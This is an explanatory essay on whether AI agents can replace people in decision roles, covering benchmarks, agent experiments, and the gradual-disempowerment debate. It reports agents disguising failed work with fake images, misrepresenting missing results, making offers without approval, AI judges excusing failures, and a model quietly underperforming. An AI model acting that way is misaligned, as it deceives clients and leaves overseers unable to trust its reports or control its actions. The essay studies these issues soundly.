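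The company that runs the cars is normally responsible for how they drive. California requires it to have at least $5 million in insurance or equivalent funds, and since July 2026 police there have been able to cite the company for traffic violations. Meeting the financial requirement isn't enough to keep a permit, however. California suspended Cruise's permits after officials said the company had not shown them the video of its car dragging a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

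### Which features made the handovers possible?

| | Mortgage underwriting | Retinopathy test | Utah renewals | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | Predicted defaults much better than underwriters in one study | 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity | Doctors agreed with 91% of recommended renewals | Far fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
| Who handles exceptions | Human underwriters | Eye specialists | Doctors, at the request of the system, the patient or the pharmacist | Remote workers and roadside staff |
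| Where people made the moral choices | Discrimination law, the facts used and the level of acceptable risk | Minimum accuracy and the choice of patients | Drug list, guidelines and rules for referral | Traffic law and the design of the car's driving |
| Who answers for mistakes | The loan's buyer, or the lender if the facts were false | The maker, if the clinic follows the instructions | Doctronic in principle, though the details are unclear | The company running the cars |

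A narrow task helped in lending and medicine because developers could test each system on nearly the same decision it would later make. Driving is evidence that the task doesn't have to be narrow, since almost anything can happen on a city street. Waymo limited where its cars drove and spent more than a decade testing them, and few institutions could afford that much testing for a system that decides benefit claims.

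A measurable outcome made it possible to tell whether the software was better than a person. Utah's prescription renewal pilot is an exception, because a patient who stays on the wrong drug may get worse slowly, and nobody may connect this with the renewal. The state allowed the pilot and relied on whether doctors agreed with the software's decisions instead of a health outcome.

Every system in the table also has a way to handle exceptions, which let developers release it before it could deal with every case itself. But an organisation can automate decisions without a working way to handle exceptions if most of the resulting harm falls on patients, as Cigna seems to have done when it rejected claims in batches.

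A system could have all four features and still see little use. The retinopathy test had a narrow task, a good trial, specialists to take the difficult cases and a maker that accepted liability. Yet a study of American insurance claims found only about 15,000 claims for this kind of automated eye test between 2018 and mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans had diabetes. A clinic still had to buy the camera, find time for the test and get an insurer to pay for it.

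## Would replacing people in most decision roles require superintelligence?

Replacing people in most decision roles would probably not require superintelligence, because people with ordinary abilities hold those roles now. A system that could do everything a competent official does, just as dependably, would be capable enough. No AI agent has yet been shown to do this across a whole role. The best agents can finish long technical tasks but fail at parts of a job that depend on other people.

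Most of the systems in the earlier sections made one kind of decision over and over. The head of a benefits office, by contrast, decides how many alerts to leave unopened, whom to promote, and whether to tell the minister that a savings target is unrealistic. Nobody can tell at the time whether most of these decisions are right, and some of the consequences take years to appear. The work is also split into many short tasks. When the management researcher Henry Mintzberg observed five American chief executives for a 1973 book, half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. Many of these tasks were probably easy on their own. Such a job is hard because it requires remembering what somebody promised last week and knowing who has to agree before anything happens.

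### How long a task can an agent finish?

The evaluator METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimates that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR estimates that horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, in autumn 2028.

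A 50% success rate is useful when someone can spot a failure cheaply and run the task again. It is much less useful for someone who has to plan an office's budget, since the mistake may not show until the money runs out. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate what a model can do more reliably. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a 27-hour horizon gives

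chance of success = 0.5^(hours / 27)

| Success rate the role requires | Longest task the agent could take on |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

These figures are rough because real agents don't fail at a perfectly constant rate, but they still show why an agent with a horizon of several working days might not be dependable enough to take over an afternoon's work.

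The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them. Cotra gives the example of a model from early 2026 whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a consistent error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the current horizon.

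Ordinary office work may be harder for agents than METR's tasks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one implied by Google's. These ratios suggest that agents are much less capable on messy tasks than on well-specified ones. Because the ratios concern extrapolations, they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

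METR's update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can automatically reward a model during training when its code runs or its sum is right, but nobody can write a quick test for whether a research plan is worth a year's funding. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. However, METR reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so they may only be some way behind on them.

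### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects clients had paid freelancers to do, such as drawing a floor plan, animating an advertisement or analysing data. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept it. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), using Anthropic's published comparisons, reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3% by November 2026, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

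Most of the failures seem to come from a lack of ability. Each agent had the client's brief and files, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and permission to do the whole job. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier AI models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another, GPT-5.5 couldn't make a proper 3D model of a bathroom, so it supplied a malformed one with a realistic picture from an image generator, which might have persuaded a client who looked only at the picture to pay.

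An AI judge did little to catch such work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. To notice the false picture, the judge would have had to inspect the 3D file in the right program, which takes skills the agent lacked. An organisation that replaced both the freelancer and the person who checks the work could therefore believe that its agents were succeeding nearly three times as often as they were.

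Agents did not succeed less often on these projects when the work took people longer, so time horizons are a poor measure of their performance here. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a skilled person would write down quickly. A manager can't assume that an agent that handles a week-long software project will also handle a ten-minute task in another field.

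AI does much better on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial managers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared AI's results with a human professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, in 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, probably in large part because freelance projects often involve graphics, audio or video, while most GDPval tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides.

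GDPval supplies the brief and the files, which removes one of the hardest parts of a professional's work. With briefs cut to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A real financial manager often starts with even less, perhaps a one-line message from a colleague who assumes the manager remembers the last meeting.

Epoch AI tried to keep more of that context by giving agents its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. The paper counts this as failure because someone would still have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers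 as a finding about the models' abilities. A person who made this mistake would need supervision, however good their code was.

Epoch already uses AI for basic chart-making, and removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. On the remaining tasks, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, even though the two named in the title led Epoch's index of general capability.

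### Running a shop

Running a shop is closer to a manager's job than a single project is, because it involves pricing, buying, customers and a budget. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and talked to customers, while people filled the fridge. The shop lost money over about a month.

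When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers talked it into a discount for Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It announced that it would end the discount, but soon offered it again. The agent had the authority to refuse and enough information to see that it was losing money. It seems to have lacked the commercial judgement to refuse and the consistency to keep to a decision.

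Anthropic later used newer models and gave the agent better records and a procedure for checking costs before it quoted a price. The shop then made money much more regularly. This suggests that missing tools and routines caused part of the earlier loss, since people also run shops better with a stock list and a price book. But the agent still misjudged its authority. It was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that American law bans such contracts, and it offered a person work as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Anthropic had added another agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but that agent approved most requests for lenient treatment, perhaps because it came from the same family of models and had the same tendency to please.

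These were 2025 models, and today's would probably run the shop better. The mistakes about authority are more likely to persist than the pricing mistakes, because an agent can check a price against its records, but the limits on what it may promise are often not written down.

### Working with colleagues

Few tests examine that problem. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty remains even when someone has the facts, a clear goal and permission to act, while organisational difficulty comes from depending on other people. For example, working out employees' start dates after a merger is technically easy, but it becomes hard when the handbook conflicts with the merger agreement, some facts are confidential and only a former employee knows why an exception exists. Of 522 prominent AI benchmarks,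 118 claimed to include any organisational difficulty, and hardly any involved work with colleagues.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests how an AI agent handles a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations. The agent has email, a calendar, files and colleagues played by another AI model. The 100 tasks are designed to be technically easy. Each has several checks, such as whether the agent updated a schedule or kept a secret, and the agent must pass all of them to pass the day.

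In one task, the agent runs a television station's programme schedule, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to rebuild the schedule, tell everyone who needs to know, and wait for the sales manager's approval before it offers the show's advertiser another slot. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, did everything right on one of three attempts, but offered the advertiser a slot without approval on the other two. Its successful attempt shows that it could do the job, and the contract in its files contained the rule, but it did not reliably identify that it lacked the authority to make the offer.

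The table shows the share of checks that agents passed.

| What the checks tested | Average of 11 models | Three best set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organisational work, apart from discretion | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness, such as keeping confidences | 61.3% | 74.1% |

Astra completed 84% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50% in all three. On a single attempt it completed 68%, so it would make at least one significant mistake on about six of 20 such working days. It would probably do better on ordinary days, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had already failed.

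Stronger models did better at almost everything, but general capability only weakly predicted how well they kept confidences. Across 15 models, scores on Epoch's index correlated at 0.30 with the pass rate on keeping confidences, compared with 0.87 for all the other checks. Giving models more time to reason led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back. The result about confidences rests on just 36 checks, and human reviewers agreed with the AI grader less often on those than on the rest. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that greater intelligence will automatically make models more discreet.

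People found the days hard too. In the study, 54 professionals took the agent's place, some with an AI assistant. On tasks graded the same way for both, the average agent's pass rate on technical checks was 26 percentage points higher than the professionals', and it did about as well on discretion. Astra beat the professionals on every kind of check. The comparison is unfair to the professionals, who were new to the company and worked on a clock running at eight times normal speed. An experienced scheduler would probably know whose approval to get. But an employer choosing between an agent and a new recruit may already prefer the agent.

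Models were also lenient when they judged one another's working days without the list of checks. Four of the five models in that experiment identified only 22–38% of the failed days as failures. Fable 5.2 noticed the unapproved offer to the advertiser but considered it acceptable because "the slot is hers to schedule". If an office appointed one agent to manage another, both could have the same mistaken idea of their authority.

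Greater ability also doesn't guarantee dependable conduct, because a model can leave undone a task it is able to do, without disclosing it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its more capable models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so.

### Could people lose these roles gradually?

An institution might replace people before agents are as capable as this evidence suggests they need to be. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that steady improvements in AI could eventually leave people with almost no influence over the economy, culture or the state, even without a sudden leap in capability or a plot by machines to seize power.

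Institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms have to pay people and then sell them things they want. A government likewise needs officials to carry out its policies, and officials can object, resign or talk to a journalist. The Robodebt scheme reduced that need, so fewer officers looked at the cases in which they would have noticed false debts. But relying too much on officials to prevent harm is risky, since they took part throughout the Dutch benefits scandal and parents were still ruined.

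The argument then depends on AI becoming "more competitive" than people in almost every function, including decision-making. This assumption is demanding, because a scoring system that ranks benefit alerts can't negotiate a budget or calm an angry supplier, and an economy full of such systems would still need people nearly everywhere. But meeting it would take much less than superintelligence, because a system can be competitive without being better than the best human, or even the average one. Many firms will prefer an agent that does a manager's job slightly worse for a hundredth of the price, as long as its mistakes cost them little.

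Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to favor firms that give AI more control over firms that insist on close human oversight. AI can be much cheaper than people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a token being a short piece of text. At those prices, reading a file of 20,000 tokens and writing a reply of 2,000 would cost 24 cents. A firm could also copy a good agent at once, whereas training a good manager takes years. Some people may stop training for a career as soon as they expect AI to take it over, which would leave firms with fewer people to choose from and more reason to use AI.

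This part of the argument is much stronger for a trading firm than for a benefits office, because no rival can take customers from the Department for Work and Pensions. Governments still face budget pressure, though.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions will have less reason to look after people's interests once they no longer need people's work. A state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits can ignore its citizens more easily than one that taxes their wages. Companies that grow rich from AI could also spend money on politics and the media, then use that influence to weaken rules that protect human jobs. People might stay comfortable while losing their say in what the economy is for, or eventually be unable to afford land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that making each AI system obey its designers would not prevent this, since obedient systems could still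 carry out what competition requires.

The step from losing work to losing power is the hardest to establish. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies politicians are afraid to cut their benefits because pensioners vote. Citizens could also own shares in AI companies, directly or through the state. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries where most adults still work, and where a government that abolished elections would face strikes and disobedient officials. Nobody has seen how secure voting rights are without those threats. Kulveit and colleagues identify a real danger but give no good way to estimate how likely it is.

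### The case for slower change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the critique of predictive optimization, expect a much less dramatic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. For nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, electric motors did little to raise factories' productivity. To benefit, owners had to rebuild factories around many small motors instead of one big steam engine, then reorganise the work and retrain staff.

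They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower work of changing organisations to use them. Developers can release a better model in months, but before using it a hospital needs trials, new contracts, trained staff and someone to accept liability. American clinics, for example, made little use of the automated eye test for years after the FDA authorised it. On this view, a 27-hour time horizon is weak evidence of how soon agents will run hospitals.

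Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control, partly because controlling a system doesn't require being smarter than it. A bank can limit which accounts an agent can reach, log what it does, and stop it automatically when it spends too much. They think firms will mostly want such controls, because an agent that makes expensive mistakes is bad for business. That is plausible when the firm pays for the mistakes. But when other people bear much of the cost, as Cigna's patients and the people who received Robodebt letters did, an organisation can sometimes benefit from a badly controlled system.

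Narayanan and Kapoor's third prediction is that a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it, just as many people moved into jobs running machines when machines took over physical labour. Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, in which the tasks that machines can't do become more valuable, supports this prediction, as does some early evidence from freelancing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours of work. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, and clients may use AI for projects that were already large. Higher pay for the freelancers who were hired also doesn't show what happened to those who weren't.

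The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is mostly about whether this new work will last. Supervising AI remains a human job only while people do it better or more cheaply than another AI system would. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will greatly surpass skilled people with good tools at tasks such as forecasting elections, where chance limits how well anyone can do. This seems right about forecasting, and earlier sections described the same limit in predictions about families and defendants. But a system that only matches a human forecaster could still replace them if it costs much less.

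### What has happened to jobs so far?

Adoption data up to late 2026 fit the slower account better. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. They estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and expected 0.6 over the next three. Orrell also cites a World Bank figure of 42.7% for AI use among American firms. The two adoption figures probably differ because the surveys covered different firms and defined use differently. Neither measures how many decisions a firm has handed over, since a company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot could count as a user in either survey.

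The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the American economy, and in May 2026 seven of them showed no evidence that it was. The overall job market was healthy. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025, although the number of jobs on company payrolls fell slightly.

Agents may nevertheless have begun to affect hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measured a firm's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with the amount of work people gave to agents each week. In a sample of 34.8 million job advertisements, a firm with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, which made agents much more capable,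 the six-month difference was 4.7%. Exposure to AI in general had no detectable effect once the analysis accounted for exposure to agents.

The decline was concentrated in jobs below senior level, and the study found no statistically significant change for senior ones. One would expect this pattern if agents can do well-defined tasks but often misjudge which decisions are theirs to make. The lack of a significant change is weak evidence that senior jobs are safe, because the study could have missed a small effect and firms cut hiring more often than they replace managers. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, so some firms may have advertised fewer jobs because their business was already in trouble.

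Similarly, in Stanford's data, AI usage tracked employment trends in occupations where people used it to automate work, but not in those where they used it to help them do the work themselves. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that what firms use AI for matters more than how many of them use it.

Low unemployment and fewer junior vacancies in 2026 are compatible with both accounts, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a change that would be hard to see in its early years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of adjustment. How firms treat supervision as agents improve would distinguish the two accounts. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow diffusion, firms will keep people in charge because checking is worth paying for. If competition drives the change, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, firms that stop checking will grow faster and their rivals will copy them, even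 though the agents still sometimes make promises they have no authority to make.
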